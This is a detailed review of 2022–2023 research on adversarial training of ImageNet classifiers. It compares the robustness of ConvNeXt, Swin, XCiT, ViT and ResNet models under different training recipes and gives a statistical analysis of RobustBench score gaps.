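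Larger XCiT models were more robust. XCiT-M12, at 8.5 billion operations, reached 45.24% robust accuracy, and XCiT-L12, at 19.0 billion, reached 47.60%, the new top score on RobustBench. The first XCiT-L12, trained with the single-step attack FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), had reached only 43.78%, less than M12. It had still scored higher than M12 under a 10-step PGD attack, 52.22% to 51.50%, but it scored lower under the stronger cross-entropy APGD attack. Training L12 with a two-step attack fixed the problem.

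### ConvNeXt-T under the same recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues also trained three other small networks with the old and new recipes. One was PoolFormer-M12, which has a transformer's layout but replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring positions.

| Network | FLOPs (G) | Usual recipe: clean / robust (%) | Light recipe: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 4.8 | 71.68 / 28.70 | 72.34 / 41.78 |
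| DeiT-S | 4.6 | 66.30 / 32.70 | 66.80 / 37.90 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4.5 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 71.64 / 44.44 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 3.2 | 65.88 / 34.08 | 66.16 / 34.72 |

Under the usual recipe, ConvNeXt-T collapsed to an accuracy of 0.08% (4 of 5,000 images), slightly below chance for 1,000 classes. Raising the attack radius gradually did not prevent the collapse. Under the light recipe, ConvNeXt-T was the most robust network in the table. It beat XCiT-S12 by 2.7 points with slightly less computation, and came within a point of XCiT-M12, which needs almost twice as much.

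This result is at odds with the paper's recommendation of transformers. The team had tuned the recipe on XCiT and did not adjust it for ConvNeXt, so any bias in the comparison probably favours XCiT. ConvNeXt-T also beat XCiT-S12, by 41.44% to 39.94%, when both were trained and tested with L2 attacks of radius 3.

To explain why some networks gain more from adversarial training, the team measured how close a cheap attack comes to a strong one. For a k-step attack δₖ and a 200-step attack δ₂₀₀, they computed

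$$d_k = \frac{L(x+\delta_k) - L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

A value near zero means that k steps raise the loss almost as much as 200 do. Throughout training, one-step attacks came closer to the 200-step attack on XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T than on a ResNet-50. They were very weak on an XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation. If training depends on attacks with few steps, a network on which those attacks work well gets better training examples. The causation could also be reversed, because successful adversarial training may itself smooth the loss and make attacks easier to compute.

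### Which parts of ConvNeXt help

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022), by the developers of AutoAttack, examines why ConvNeXt-T is so much more robust than a ResNet-50 of similar size, although neither uses attention. Croce and Hein went through the changes from ResNet to ConvNeXt again, this time measuring robust accuracy. They first trained a network of each design normally, then used it as the starting point for 16 epochs of one-step adversarial training, a method called clean initialisation. They tested the networks on 1,000 images with the two APGD attacks, and also with L2 attacks of radius 2, which they had not used in training.

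| Design | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, L-infinity (%) | Robust accuracy, L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| GELU only | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| Patch stem only | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| The same with wider depthwise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| The same with ConvNeXt's stage ratio | 66.3 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| The same with inverted bottleneck | 66.0 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
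| The same with fewer activations and normalisations | 64.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

The patch stem and GELU barely changed clean accuracy when Liu and colleagues developed ConvNeXt. In this sequence, the two together raised L-infinity robustness by 5.3 points, although neither did much alone. A design choice can therefore affect robustness far more than clean accuracy. Using fewer activations and normalisations, which had helped clean accuracy, lowered robust accuracy here. The smaller steps in the table may be noise, because the sampling error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points and each design had only one short run.

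The patch stem's largest effect was on the unseen L2 attacks, where it more than doubled the score. Croce and Hein conjecture that the stem reduces the number of dimensions by handling separate patches. For a vector with d entries,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

so the two norms are closer when d is small, and training against one kind of attack should help more against the other. They offer no direct test of this idea.

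Next, they trained three networks for 100 epochs, with light augmentation and clean initialisation. One was a "modified" ResNet-50 with only the patch stem, GELU and wider depthwise convolutions. They compared these with networks from earlier work, using the full AutoAttack on 1,000 images with an L2 radius of 2 and an L1 radius of 75.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
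|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 69.2 | 38.2 | 19.9 | 4.1 |
| DeiT-S, Bai and colleagues | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 21.5 |
| XCiT-S12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.9 | 36.7 | 18.9 | 3.9 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 |

Three changes to a ResNet-50 made it more robust than XCiT-S12, which is strong evidence that robustness at this level doesn't require attention. RobArch and RaWideResNet, two later ResNet redesigns, took the same approach. ConvNeXt-T's 4.5-point lead over XCiT-S12 is less informative than the 2.7-point lead under a shared recipe, because ConvNeXt-T also had clean initialisation and a stronger training attack when it achieved the larger lead.

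The transformers were better against unseen attacks. DeiT-S trailed ConvNeXt-T by more than 10 points against L-infinity attacks, but led it by almost 10 against L2 and by 12 against L1.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Croce and Hein wanted to use one-step training for the 100-epoch runs, but catastrophic overfitting occurred in both ConvNeXt-T and the modified ResNet-50. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure in *Fast is better than free* (2020). During a seemingly normal run, accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero, while accuracy against the one-step training attack stays high.

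This happens because a one-step attack explores so little of the L-infinity box. FGSM is a single PGD step from the original image with α equal to the full radius ε, so it always ends at a corner of the box. A network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust everywhere or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points to a harmless corner. The second solution, a form of gradient masking, makes the training attack fail, but a multi-step attack still finds the errors because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

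Catastrophic overfitting differs from the collapse of ConvNeXt-T under heavy augmentation. ConvNeXt-T lost its clean accuracy too, which would be easy to notice during training. After catastrophic overfitting, clean accuracy can look normal, so only a test with a stronger attack reveals the problem. XCiT-L12's weak first run may have been a mild case of catastrophic overfitting.

More attack steps prevented the failure. ConvNeXt-T needed two and the modified ResNet-50 up to three, which raises the number of passes per image from about two to three or four. For a fair comparison, Croce and Hein also trained the ordinary ResNet-50 with two steps, and it scored 36.7%, the same as Bai and colleagues' one-step version. So the extra steps are unlikely to explain much of the modified network's 7.3-point lead over the ordinary one.

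### Longer training

The first strong Swin results came from EasyRobust, an open-source training library from Alibaba. Mao and colleagues released it in 2022 with several trained networks but no accompanying paper. Debenedetti and colleagues emailed them to ask about the training settings. The Swins had trained for 300 epochs, three times as long as the XCiTs, with light augmentation plus random changes in lighting. Swin-S reached 73.41% clean and 46.76% robust accuracy, and Swin-B reached 75.05% and 47.42%.

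Swin-B nearly matched XCiT-L12 with about a fifth less computation per image, but after far more training. Its robust accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than Swin-S's, with almost twice the computation, which suggests that this recipe did not suit the larger network especially well.

A plain ViT-B scored about 53.5%, 6 points above XCiT-L12, after training for 300 epochs with the usual heavy augmentation, which Debenedetti and colleagues had advised against. Singh and colleagues, who report the figure, call it the most robust ImageNet model before their own work. It almost certainly comes from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), by Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal. Singh and colleagues suggest that the long schedule helped, because it lets the learning rate rise more slowly at the start, when runs are most likely to fail. The light recipe evidently suits small networks trained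 for 100 epochs but does not apply generally.

### Transformers and convolutional networks at the end of 2022

Published opinions differed. Bai and colleagues held that convolutional networks and transformers are about equally robust when trained alike. Debenedetti and colleagues attributed transformers' earlier poor results to bad training recipes and expected a large gain from switching to transformers. Croce and Hein judged ConvNeXt more robust to the attack used in training, and transformers more robust to other attacks. A plain ViT had the highest score.

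Differences in training had effects large enough to outweigh all of this. Croce and colleagues' list also includes a Swin-B and a ViT-B from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo and colleagues, 2022), with robust accuracies of 38.30% and 34.40%. EasyRobust's Swin-B scored 9 points higher than that Swin-B, and the 300-epoch ViT-B scored 19 points higher than that ViT-B. By contrast, the best and worst L-infinity scores among the networks that Croce and Hein compared under the full AutoAttack differ by less than 11 points. The training runs differed in length, attack steps, augmentation and starting weights, often all at once.

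The fairest comparison trained ConvNeXt-T, XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S with the same light recipe. ConvNeXt-T did best, so the claim that transformers are inherently more robust to L-infinity attacks looked doubtful by then. But the comparison covered only small networks, each trained once, and the stronger of the two transformers contained convolutions. Neither of the two teams that trained a ConvNeXt went beyond size T, and neither trained a Swin.

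## February 2023: Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L take the lead

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained ConvNeXt and Swin side by side at sizes S, B and L. Their Swin-L reached 59.56% robust accuracy on RobustBench and their ConvNeXt-L 58.48%, about 11 to 12 points above XCiT-L12, the best entry of 2022. (The first author, Chang Liu, worked on neither the Swin nor the ConvNeXt paper.)

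The networks belong to a larger project, ARES-Bench (ARES stands for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety), which tests 55 ImageNet classifiers against attacks and on unusual images such as sketches and objects seen from odd viewpoints. The team collected most of the normally trained networks from other groups and adversarially trained twelve networks itself: four ResNets, two ViTs, three ConvNeXts and three Swins.

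### Three attack steps and 300 epochs

The training attack is 3-step PGD at radius 4/255, with a step size of two thirds of the radius, or about 2.67/255. Three steps add up to 8/255, the full width of the L-infinity box, so the attack can reach the opposite side from any starting point. The other settings follow the normal Swin training recipe, except for the ResNets, which the team trained in an older style.

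| Setting | ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 300 | 95 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD with momentum |
| Learning rate | 0.0005, falling smoothly | 0.2, cut to a tenth every 30 epochs |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Images per update | 512 | 512 |
| Augmentation | RandAugment, Mixup, Random Erasing, colour changes | Same |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | Same |
| Weight averaging | 0.9998 | Same |

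Mixup blends the labels of the two images as well as the pixels, both in the same random proportion λ:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

An image blended from 70% dog and 30% boat has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "boat". Label smoothing of 0.1 takes a tenth of the target probability and spreads it over all the classes.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network for testing. After every update, the copy's weights are set to 0.9998 times their old values plus 0.0002 times the current weights of the network being trained. This averages over roughly the last 5,000 updates, or about two epochs at 512 images per update.

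The whole run takes 1,200 passes per image, compared with 380 for the ResNets and about 200 for XCiT-S12 under the light recipe.

### Mixup and the other parts of the recipe

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe on Swin-S, training a new network for each combination. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 1,000 random validation images.

| Swin-S trained with | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
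|---|---|---|
| None of the parts below | 73.9 | 48.7 |
| RandAugment | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| RandAugment, Mixup | 76.4 | 54.9 |
| RandAugment, Mixup, label smoothing | 76.9 | 55.4 |
| The same three and weight decay 0.01 | 77.1 | 54.7 |
| The same three and weight decay 0.05 | 76.7 | 54.4 |
| The same three and weight decay 0.1 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| The same three and weight averaging | 76.6 | 55.6 |

Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points gained. The gains from RandAugment, label smoothing and weight averaging are 10, 5 and 2 images out of 1,000, too few to show that any of the three helps. Each increase in weight decay lowered robust accuracy. The total drop is only 17 images, but the steady decline is somewhat stronger evidence than a single comparison would be.

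These results look like the reverse of the light recipe, which succeeded because of weaker augmentation and more weight decay, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Debenedetti and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a one-step attack, and they had found one-step attacks very weak on a network trained with heavy augmentation. A three-step attack may remove that problem. Longer training also gives a network more time to overfit, or learn the training images too specifically, and Liu and colleagues say augmentation prevents this. They suggest that weight decay then becomes unnecessary and only restricts what the network can learn. No experiment varied the schedule, the attack and the augmentation separately, so this explanation is still a guess.

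All three larger ConvNeXts also trained successfully with heavy augmentation (RandAugment, Mixup and Random Erasing), whereas ConvNeXt-T had collapsed to chance accuracy under the usual recipe in 2022. The published settings do not mention CutMix, which was part of the mix of augmentations that had caused the collapse.

Most of the improvement over earlier transformers seems to come from the training recipe. XCiT-M12 and Swin-S need almost the same computation per image. On the same 1,000 images, XCiT-M12 scored 47.0%, while Swin-S scored 48.7% with the plainest recipe and 55.6% with the full one. EasyRobust's Swin-B, trained for as long but with light augmentation, scored almost 9 points below the new Swin-B's RobustBench score.

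### Starting from pre-trained weights

The team also asked whether adversarial training goes better from weights that a network has already learned elsewhere. They tried three sources:

- **ImageNet-21K**, another name for ImageNet-22K.
- **SimMIM**, a form of masked pre-training similar to that of ConvNeXt V2.
- **CLIP**, which trains an image network and a text network together to match pictures with their captions. The team kept only the image network.

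Swin-B reached 57.3% robust accuracy from random weights, 57.4% from ImageNet-21K weights and 55.9% from SimMIM weights. Starting from ImageNet-21K weights shortened training, but starting from SimMIM weights did not. After 100 epochs, the ImageNet-21K network was about as robust against a 10-step PGD attack as the one trained from random weights. Its clean accuracy fell early in adversarial training and never fully recovered, but it ended at 77.5%, compared with 76.6% from random weights.

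Starting from CLIP weights instead of random ones lowered ViT-B's robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8% and its clean accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0%. Liu and colleagues think that the weights of an image network trained to match text have to change a lot once the text network is removed. They may be right, but they tried only one set of training settings, and a different learning rate might have preserved more of what CLIP had learned. They also did not try starting from weights produced by ordinary, non-adversarial ImageNet training, as Singh and colleagues did later that year.

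The starting weights of the two L networks are unclear. The 300-epoch schedule is for runs without pre-training, but Liu and colleagues write in their conclusion that ImageNet-21K weights let them reach record robustness at a larger model size without a huge amount of computation. Their only normally trained Swin-L was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. If Swin-L started from such weights and ConvNeXt-L did not, the two networks differed in training data as well as architecture. The Swin-B test, which showed a gain of 0.1 points in robust accuracy, suggests that this would matter little for robustness, but the effect may be different in a network twice the size.

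### Scores on 1,000 and on 5,000 images

The table shows the team's results on 1,000 images next to the RobustBench scores that Croce and colleagues list, which come from 5,000 images. A dash means the network is not in that list.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 1,000 images (%) | Robust accuracy, 1,000 images (%) | Robust accuracy, RobustBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 59.56 |
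| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 58.48 |
| Swin-B | 76.6 | 57.3 | 56.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.2 | 56.8 | 55.82 |
| Swin-S | 76.6 | 55.6 | – |
| ConvNeXt-S | 77.3 | 54.3 | – |
| ViT-B | 74.7 | 49.7 | – |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and colleagues | 75.8 | 49.6 | 47.60 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4 | 46.7 | – |
| WideResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 70.2 | 41.7 | 38.14 |

Swin has higher robust accuracy than ConvNeXt at every size, by 1.3 points at S, 0.5 at B and 2.2 at L. Its lead is smaller on RobustBench, at 0.34 points for B and 1.08 for L. Size matters more than family here, since going from B to L adds 3.4 points for Swin and 2.7 for ConvNeXt on RobustBench and takes a little over twice the computation per image.

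Clean accuracy on all 50,000 validation images is 0.3 points higher for ConvNeXt at sizes S and B, and 0.6 points higher for Swin at size L.

The study appeared again in 2025. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite that version in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* and give the same scores as the 2023 version for Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and ResNet-101. They also repeated the tests on all four models with the same 1,000 images and confirmed the results. The 2023 version's figure for Swin-B's accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack is less dependable. It is 63.2% in one table and 73.4% in another, although the AutoAttack scores agree.

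### Other radii, other norms and unusual images

A ranking at a single radius could depend on the radius chosen. The team therefore ran a binary search for each image to find the smallest radius at which AutoAttack succeeds, and plotted accuracy against radius. The curves of the adversarially trained networks are nearly parallel, so the order of the architectures stays much the same across radii.

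The exception is an older ResNet-152 with "feature denoising", which was trained against larger perturbations. The main text lists the training radius as 16/255, but the appendix lists it as 8/255. The older model scored 41.0% at 4/255, below the 46.7% of the team's own ResNet-152, but it scored higher than that model at 8/255.

Against unseen L2 attacks of radius 0.5, Swin-L kept 74.7% accuracy and ConvNeXt-L 73.7%. XCiT-L12 and ConvNeXt-B tied at 71.4%, although ConvNeXt-B was 7 points ahead under the L-infinity attack. This fits Croce and Hein's earlier finding that transformers lose less accuracy against attacks they have not trained on. However, the radius is small, whereas Croce and Hein used a radius of 2. Swin-L lost only 5 points from its clean accuracy, which leaves little room for networks to differ.

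Adversarial training made both models less accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of unattacked natural photographs chosen because an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 36.6% to 12.2%, and Swin-B's from 35.8% to 13.1%. But accuracy rose on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, from 51.3% to 56.8% for ConvNeXt-B and from 46.6% to 53.5% for Swin-B.

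The team suspected that robust networks rely more on overall shape and less on fine texture. To test this, they blurred each image to remove fine detail and looked for the strongest blur at which the network still gave the right label. The resulting score is lower when a network needs less detail. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B both scored 28.1 after normal training. Adversarial training lowered their scores by similar amounts, to 21.6 for Swin-B and 22.5 for ConvNeXt-B.

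### Transformers against convolutional networks, in two versions

Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that adversarial training on transformers "performs much better than CNNs" (convolutional neural networks), but in their results section they call CNNs "competitive (albeit slightly worse)". They also credit different design features for the outcome in the two passages.

The scores support the second version. ConvNeXt-L beats ViT-B and XCiT-L12 by more than 10 points, and even ConvNeXt-S beats them by more than 4. Swin is the only architecture that scores higher than ConvNeXt, and the margin is small.

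The first version holds only if ResNets represent all convolutional networks, and these ResNets represented them poorly. The team trained them for less than a third as many epochs as the other networks, with a recipe that wasn't good even for ResNets. On the same 1,000 images, the team's ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, while the one Salman and colleagues trained in 2020 scored 36.9%. The team's WideResNet-50-2 scored 39.3%, compared with 41.7% for its 2020 counterpart. A better recipe might have narrowed the gap between ResNets and transformers.

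### A lead of 54 images

Swin-L withstood the attacks on 2,978 of RobustBench's 5,000 images and ConvNeXt-L on 2,924, a gap of 54 images, or 1.08 percentage points. Another random set of 5,000 images would have given somewhat different counts, so the gap could be due to chance.

For a network with robust accuracy p tested on n random images, the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically strays from its true value, is

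$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5956 \times 0.4044}{5000}} \approx 0.0069$$

The standard error is 0.69 points for Swin-L and 0.70 for ConvNeXt-L. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.69² + 0.70²), or 0.98 points. The observed gap is only 1.1 times as large. Two equally robust networks would show a gap at least that large 27% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 3.0 points, so this unpaired test does not show which network is more robust.

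But the networks were tested on the same images, so much of the luck in which images were chosen affects their scores in the same way. Ten networks have scores on both the team's 1,000 images and RobustBench's 5,000, and all ten scored lower on the 5,000, by between 1.0 and 3.6 points. Different weights do not explain the drop for the two L networks, because Reznik and colleagues took those weights from RobustBench and still reproduced the higher scores on the 1,000 images. The smaller set was easier, which raised both networks' scores, so most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

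A paired test makes use of this. Images on which both networks succeed, or both fail, contain no information about which is better. Let b be the number of images on which only Swin-L is right, and c the number on which only ConvNeXt-L is right. If the networks are equally robust, each of these b + c images is like a coin flip, and the gap measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

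This is McNemar's test. The scores show that b − c is 54 but not what b + c is, and the test's result depends on that sum.

| Share of images on which exactly one network is right | Only Swin-L right | Only ConvNeXt-L right | Gap in standard errors | Chance of so large a gap between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 152 | 98 | 3.4 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 277 | 223 | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| 15% | 402 | 348 | 2.0 | 4.9% |
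| 20% | 527 | 473 | 1.7 | 8.8% |
| 30% | 777 | 723 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 48% | 1,236 | 1,182 | 1.1 | 27% |

In the last row, the networks' errors are unrelated, and the result is the same as in the unpaired test. Swin-L's lead is significant at the usual 5% threshold if the images that exactly one network classifies correctly make up no more than about 15% of the total. ConvNeXt-L can then be right where Swin-L is wrong on at most 7% of the images.

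The public RobustBench record for a network lists total accuracies but no results for individual images, so it does not give the missing number. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that found that, on unattacked images, a weaker classifier is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. That would put the share near the top of the table. The share could be higher under attack, though, because AutoAttack alters each image differently for each network to exploit that network's weak points. A share of 10 to 20% seems plausible for two networks with nearly the same training, and the threshold is in the middle of that range.

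The original study's 1,000 images add a little evidence. Swin-L classified 623 of them correctly and ConvNeXt-L 601. Two independent random draws from the validation set would share only about 100 images, so the two tests barely overlap. Combined, they give Swin-L a lead of 76 images in about 6,000, which is statistically significant if the share of images that only one model classifies correctly is below about 25%. The team's Swin-L is therefore probably slightly more robust than its ConvNeXt-L.

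Anyone with enough computing power could settle the matter by running AutoAttack on both networks and comparing the results image by image. RobustBench distributes the weights of both, and the project's code library, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, also includes trained networks.

Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are 17 images apart on RobustBench. That difference would be statistically significant only if there were 75 images or fewer (1.5% of the total) that one network got right and the other got wrong. Two different architectures are very unlikely to agree that closely, so the two networks are tied on this evidence.

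### One training run per network

Even a perfect paired test would compare only two particular sets of weights. Retraining either network with different random starting weights and a different order of images would give a slightly different score. Liu and colleagues report one run per network, which is understandable at 1,200 passes per image, so the size of this variation is unknown. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and a 1.08-point gap would not be unusual. Testing on all 50,000 validation images would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from training.

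Swin came out ahead of ConvNeXt in separate comparisons at all three sizes. If the two families were equally robust, one of them would still win all three by chance a quarter of the time.

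## March to October 2023: a cheaper recipe for robust ConvNeXts

The ARES-Bench recipe of Liu and colleagues takes 1,200 passes per training image. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B to 54.34% robust accuracy with 150 passes, only 1.5 points below the ConvNeXt-B from ARES-Bench. They released their study of ConvNeXt and ViT in March 2023 and published the final version at NeurIPS later that year.

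Much of the saving comes from clean initialisation, which used public weights that others had already trained. Producing those weights with the standard ConvNeXt recipe takes 300 epochs, which adds 300 passes per image, twice as many as the adversarial training itself. Even with these included, the total is well under half of 1,200 passes.

### ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, step by step

The team built up its recipe in four steps. The first run started from random weights, used only random cropping for augmentation, and trained for 50 epochs with 2-step APGD. The second started from the public weights. The third added heavy augmentation (RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing), and the fourth extended training to 300 epochs.

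| Recipe, each row including the changes above | ConvNeXt-T: clean / robust (%) | ViT-S: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random cropping | 64.0 / 37.1 | 61.5 / 31.8 |
| Clean initialisation | 69.4 / 41.6 | 66.8 / 39.1 |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0 / 46.5 | 65.2 / 39.2 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4 / 48.6 | 69.2 / 44.0 |

The two networks gained about the same in total, 11.5 points for ConvNeXt-T and 12.2 for ViT-S, but at different steps. Heavy augmentation immediately gave ConvNeXt-T 4.9 points but gave ViT-S nothing in 50 epochs. ViT-S then gained more than twice as much as ConvNeXt-T from longer training. These results contradict the 2022 claim by Mo and colleagues that longer adversarial training doesn't improve robustness.

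Attention doesn't seem to explain ViT's slower progress. Singh and colleagues also trained the isotropic ConvNeXt, which has ViT's layout but no attention. Its robust accuracy went from 38.9% with clean initialisation to 38.5% with heavy augmentation and 44.2% after 300 epochs, almost exactly like ViT-S. The ordinary four-stage ConvNeXt-T ended 4.4 points higher than the isotropic one. So at this size, layout mattered far more than the choice between convolution and attention, as it had for clean accuracy in the original ConvNeXt experiments.

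The quality of the starting weights matters too, at least for ViT. In an early version of the study, the team started from weaker networks that it had trained normally for only 100 epochs with random cropping. From such a start, ViT-S reached 30.4% robust accuracy, no better than from random weights, while the public weights gave 39.1%. ConvNeXt-T reached 41.6% from either start. (The early figures come from only the two APGD attacks in AutoAttack, so they may be slightly too high.)

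### Why clean initialisation makes heavy augmentation usable

Singh and colleagues got their largest single gain on ConvNeXt-T from heavy augmentation with four methods. Debenedetti and colleagues had advised against heavy augmentation in adversarial training, and their own ConvNeXt-T had collapsed to 0.08% accuracy with the same four methods.

A likely explanation is that adversarial training from random weights can get stuck in the first epochs. A network that assigns every class a probability of 1/1,000, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. No attack can raise that loss, because the output doesn't depend on the image, so training can settle there. To reach a lower loss, the network has to learn features that predict the class even under attack, and blended or distorted images make such features harder to learn.

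A normally trained network already has useful features for all 1,000 classes. The public ConvNeXt weights also come from training with heavy augmentation, so the network can already handle blended images when adversarial training starts. Adversarial training then only has to make the existing features more robust.

This explanation fits the 2022 collapse, but the ablation doesn't test it directly, because no run combined random weights with heavy augmentation. Clean initialisation also can't be strictly necessary, since the ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B in ARES-Bench apparently started from random weights and trained successfully with heavy augmentation, although without CutMix and with a stronger attack.

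Heavier augmentation improved the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a modified first layer. After 50 epochs, its robust accuracy was 42.2% with random cropping, 45.3% with the light augmentation that Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. For a similarly modified ViT-S, the three scores were 44.3%, 43.6% and 44.0%. Light augmentation remains a reasonable choice for a small ViT on a short schedule.

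The light recipe's other main recommendation, a weight decay of 0.5, did much more damage. With clean initialisation and heavy augmentation, raising weight decay from the usual 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5% and the ViT's from 44.0% to 37.2%. Shrinking the weights that strongly may erase much of what the network learned in normal training, which is not a problem for a network that starts from random weights.

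The stronger training attack explains little of the improvement over 2022. The modified ConvNeXt-T still reached 46.4% when trained for 50 epochs with one attack step instead of two, compared with 44.4% for the 2022 ConvNeXt-T after 110 epochs of one-step training. Going from two steps to three in the 300-epoch run added 0.7 points.

### A convolutional stem

In these experiments, Singh and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt's patch stem with a convolutional stem made of two 3 × 3 convolutions, each with a stride of 2 and followed by LayerNorm and GELU. The first convolution shrinks the grid from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112, and the second shrinks it to 56 × 56, the size the rest of the network requires. Each position in this final grid now depends on a 7 × 7 area of the image that overlaps the areas of its neighbours. The change increases ConvNeXt-T's computation by 2.9% and its parameter count by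 0.1%.

ViT has to shrink the image by a factor of 16, so its convolutional stem has four layers. The design comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found in 2021 that it makes normal ViT training more stable. No public weights existed for the modified networks, so the team kept the original networks' public weights for everything after the stem, gave the stem random weights, and trained the whole network normally for another 50 to 100 epochs before adversarial training.

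After 300 epochs, the stem had raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy against L-infinity attacks only from 48.6% to 49.5%. Accuracy against unseen attacks rose much more, from 38.0% to 48.4% for L2 attacks of radius 2 and from 14.9% to 24.5% for L1 attacks of radius 75. ViT-S improved on all three, from 44.0% to 48.1% against L-infinity attacks, from 37.5% to 50.4% against L2 and from 15.1% to 26.7% against L1. With stems in both models, ConvNeXt-T's L-infinity lead over ViT-S shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4.

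A good part of the convolutional stem's 10-point gains for ConvNeXt-T comes from preventing a loss that heavy augmentation causes in the patch-stem network. With clean initialisation and random cropping, the versions with and without the convolutional stem both scored 42.4% against L2 attacks. Heavy augmentation lowered the patch-stem version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional-stem version to 47.8%. The 2022 ConvNeXt-T by Debenedetti and colleagues, which has a patch stem and used light augmentation, scores 45.3% against L2 and 21.8% against L1, only about 3 points below the best convolutional-stem version.

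The benefit also depends on size. These are the scores after 50 epochs with clean initialisation and heavy augmentation:

| Network | L-infinity (%), patch → convolutional stem | L2 (%), patch → convolutional stem | L1 (%), patch → convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5 → 47.5 | 38.1 → 47.8 | 14.9 → 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 52.3 → 52.4 | 43.8 → 50.9 | 19.5 → 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3 → 54.4 | 48.5 → 50.1 | 23.7 → 24.8 |
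| ViT-S | 39.2 → 44.0 | 37.3 → 47.1 | 16.2 → 25.9 |
| ViT-M | 47.2 → 48.8 | 49.0 → 50.6 | 29.2 → 28.1 |
| ViT-B | 50.0 → 52.6 | 52.1 → 54.4 | 33.1 → 31.2 |

The stem's L2 gain for ConvNeXt falls from 9.7 points at size T to 7.0 at S and 1.5 at B, even though the team added a third convolution to the ConvNeXt-B stem because two helped so little. The larger ViTs become slightly weaker against L1 attacks. The stem adds so little overhead that it is worth including at any size, but it improves a base-size ConvNeXt only slightly.

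### What the stem changes

To find out which feature of the stem helps, the team trained ConvNeXt-T with several designs for 50 epochs each.

| Stem of ConvNeXt-T | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, moving 4 pixels (patch stem) | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7 × 7, moving 4 pixels | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7 × 7, then 3 × 3, each moving 2 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5 × 5, then 3 × 3, each moving 2 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
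| 3 × 3, then 3 × 3, each moving 2 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Small kernels in the first layer appear to matter more than overlap between neighbouring areas, since the single 7 × 7 convolution also overlaps but barely changes the L2 score. However, these quick tests skipped the normal training of the new stems. When the team trained the last two designs properly before attacking them, the two scored almost the same, and the team chose the 3 × 3 version because it needs less computation.

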